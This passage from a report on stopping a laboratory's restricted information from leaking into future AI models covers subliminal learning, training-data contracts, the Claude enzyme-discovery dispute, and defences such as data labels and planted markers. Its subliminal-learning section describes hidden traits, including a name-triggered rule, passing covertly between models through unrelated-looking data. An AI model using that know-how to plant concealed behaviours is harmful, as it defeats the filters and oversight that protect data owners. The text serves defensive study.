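Filtering out every mention of a secret may not be enough either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

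A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let the teacher's weights be $\Phi_0 + \Delta$, where $\Phi_0$ is the base and $\Delta$ is what the teacher learned. The student starts at $\Phi_0$ and takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated prompts. If the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs change with the weights, the step is approximately

$$\delta = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

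where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's weights, and it moves towards them whenever $\Delta$ affects the outputs at all. A student that starts from other weights has no such guarantee.

Compartment adapters share a base model by design, so this is a concern if one adapter trains on text that another helped to write. The risk is probably lower for a new base model trained from scratch. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured the difference with small student models that learned animal preferences from a teacher model's number sequences. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

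| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
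| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 6% in any row, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base, but it is much weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. If the laboratory builds its next base model by continuing to train the current one, it should expect results closer to those for shared starting weights.

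Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on adapters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One rank-32 student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference by fine-tuning all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. The question remains open for large models. The findings on adapters are less reassuring, because several preferences transferred best at rank 64, which AdapterSwap and other access-control experiments also used.

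### Whether facts can pass the same way

A preference for owls is much simpler than a chip's memory size, but Dubiński and colleagues also tested more complex traits, including one the base model couldn't have known. They created a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher model to predict its outputs. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers removed digits and words related to the task before training a student model on the rest.

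When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, it explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When it learned only from the text, it explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four whole numbers. The laboratory should therefore give the teacher's probabilities the same label as the text and store them only if it needs them.

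Training on text alone strengthened a skill the student already had. In one test, students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after they trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position in number sequences then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and for none containing a man's. A student can therefore learn a conditional rule as well as a general tendency.

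None of these experiments tested whether a student can learn an isolated fact, such as a delivery date, from unrelated text. The closest evidence comes from Behrens and Zdeborová, who, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), showed that distillation can pass on information about examples the teacher had memorised and the student had never seen.

Isolated facts probably transfer less well than preferences. In the calculation above, the student learns only the parts of $\Delta$ that affect the teacher's outputs on the training prompts. A love of owls might slightly affect many outputs, but a delivery date probably has almost no effect on a list of random words. Nief and colleagues also found that, at ranks below 64, most of an animal preference lay in a single direction of the adapter's update, whereas the adapters that Xu, Hong and colleagues trained on phone numbers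 needed far more directions to recall a full list.

The laboratory could test this by training an adapter on a few hundred invented facts, having it write code on unrelated subjects, removing every mention of the facts, and training a new adapter on the result. If the new adapter gave the invented facts a higher probability than equally plausible alternatives, the laboratory would have to treat everything its adapters write as restricted, even text that mentions no secrets. Until someone runs such a test, plainly written secrets such as the comment about memory are the more urgent problem.

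### Contracts and promises about training

An organisation that uses another company's model depends on that company's promises, such as Microsoft's assurance about its top-secret cloud. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for civilian agencies. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, the rules require contracts to forbid suppliers from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs or the resulting outputs without express consent. The law firm PilieroMazza says contractors will need ways to isolate the data.

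Including outputs is important because the agent's code comment was an output. But the wording may not cover a supplier that trains an internal model on the data and then uses that model to write training examples for a commercial one. A careful contract would also cover models trained on other models' outputs.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, from these rules. Covington (2025), another law firm, notes that the memo also excludes the intelligence agencies and AI that a contractor uses incidentally.

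An agreement that bans training on users' data may still allow other uses of it. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report in Science, explains that agreements may deal separately with storage, review and the analysis of anonymised or combined data. Some services also make exceptions for feedback and safety reviews. Combined data can be revealing in a small field, where a few people who keep asking about the same unusual problem stand out.

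Companies do analyse such conversations. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers to measure what they use the chatbot for. That is very different from training a model on their ideas, but a laboratory that wants to keep its research direction secret should ask its provider about both.

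### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell what a model learned from its users. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes sit near repeated stretches of DNA, an arrangement resembling the gene-editing system CRISPR.

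Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing its findings. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on the Times story.

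Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported for CNN that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

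The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. Anyone who searched the same DNA data could have noticed the same repeats, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". But Anthropic's denial is hard to check, because outsiders can't inspect its training data or access logs.

Testing Claude wouldn't easily show whether Anthropic had trained on the Copenhagen drafts either. Membership inference could check whether Claude gives the drafts unusually high probability, but outsiders rarely get the token probabilities it needs. The team had also used Claude to help write its manuscripts, and a model tends to give high probability to text in its own style, so a high result wouldn't prove that Anthropic had trained on the drafts.

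Mathematicians had a similar dispute with OpenAI that month. Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work he had done with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped the company solve a famous problem. OpenAI said its investigation had ruled this out. Research POP notes that neither Buckmaster nor Mestre claimed to have proof.

Some scientists now limit what they share with AI systems. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has decided to stop using Claude. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sandra Laurentino, a biologist at the University of Münster, replaces variable names with generic labels before asking an AI system to check her code. The same report says a secret can leak without any action by its owner, when an outside reviewer uploads a confidential grant application to a chatbot. Some research funders, including the Wellcome Trust,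 have banned such uploads.

### Keeping secrets out of the next base model

A laboratory that trains its own models has the records that outsiders lack. It can attach a label to everything its agents write and exclude all restricted text from general training. If $P$ is the public training data, $Y$ is everything that staff and agents have written, and $\ell(y)$ is the set of compartments that text $y$ draws on, the training set for the next base model is

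$$T = P \cup \{\,y \in Y : \ell(y) = \varnothing\,\}.$$

The launch script would have the chip-plans label because the agent wrote it with that adapter loaded, so the script would stay out of $T$. The laboratory could still use the script to train an adapter for people with the right clearances. Ratings and token probabilities need labels too. For instance, a chip designer's rating should have the chip-plans label even if the rated answer doesn't.

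This rule excludes a lot of harmless text, and someone will eventually want to relax it. Even if a reviewer has already cleared an answer for one colleague to read, the laboratory should require a separate approval before training on it. The laboratory can ask the colleague to keep the answer confidential, but a base model trained on it may repeat it to anyone.

Labels also fail when people retype a secret or paste it into an unlabelled file. Keeping a separate log store for each clearance limits the damage. If the general training team's account can read only the unrestricted store, a forgotten filter won't expose the others. Safety staff may still need to read every log to look for misuse. Any classifier they train on those logs should get the logs' combined label, because restricted information could otherwise leak through it.

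Filters can then search the remaining text for codenames, part numbers and passages copied from restricted files. They work well for exact strings but miss paraphrases, and a single missed file could be enough to expose restricted knowledge. They also can't stop subliminal learning.

Comparing models might catch some of what word filters miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of the subliminal learning effect disappeared when a few "divergence tokens" were left out of training. These are tokens at positions where teachers with different traits would choose differently. The laboratory could run the base model over an agent's text and flag places where the adapter had changed the most likely next token. The chip's memory size would probably be flagged. But this wouldn't catch everything, since Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia models the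 overall frequency of each number was enough to preserve 40% to 92% of the transfer.

Planted markers can show whether these defences have failed. For each marker, the laboratory invents 1,000 part numbers in the same format, adds one, chosen at random, to the chip plans, and keeps the other 999 out of every document. If the next base model has learned nothing from the chip plans, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it assigns the planted number the highest probability of the 1,000. With 100 such markers across the ten compartments, there is about a 10% chance that at least one planted number ranks first by chance, but only about a 0.5% chance that two or more do.

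Failing to find a marker proves less than finding one. A model may not memorise a string that it saw only once, and an agent that paraphrases the chip plans may pass on the memory size but leave out the invented part number. Markers that agents have a reason to mention, such as the name of an imaginary test machine, would spread further, but they must not mislead anyone doing real work.

The laboratory should also search the training set for the markers before training begins, when it can respond to a leak by removing some files and tracing how they got there. If it finds a marker only in the finished model, it may have to go back to a checkpoint from before the leak and repeat the rest of the training.
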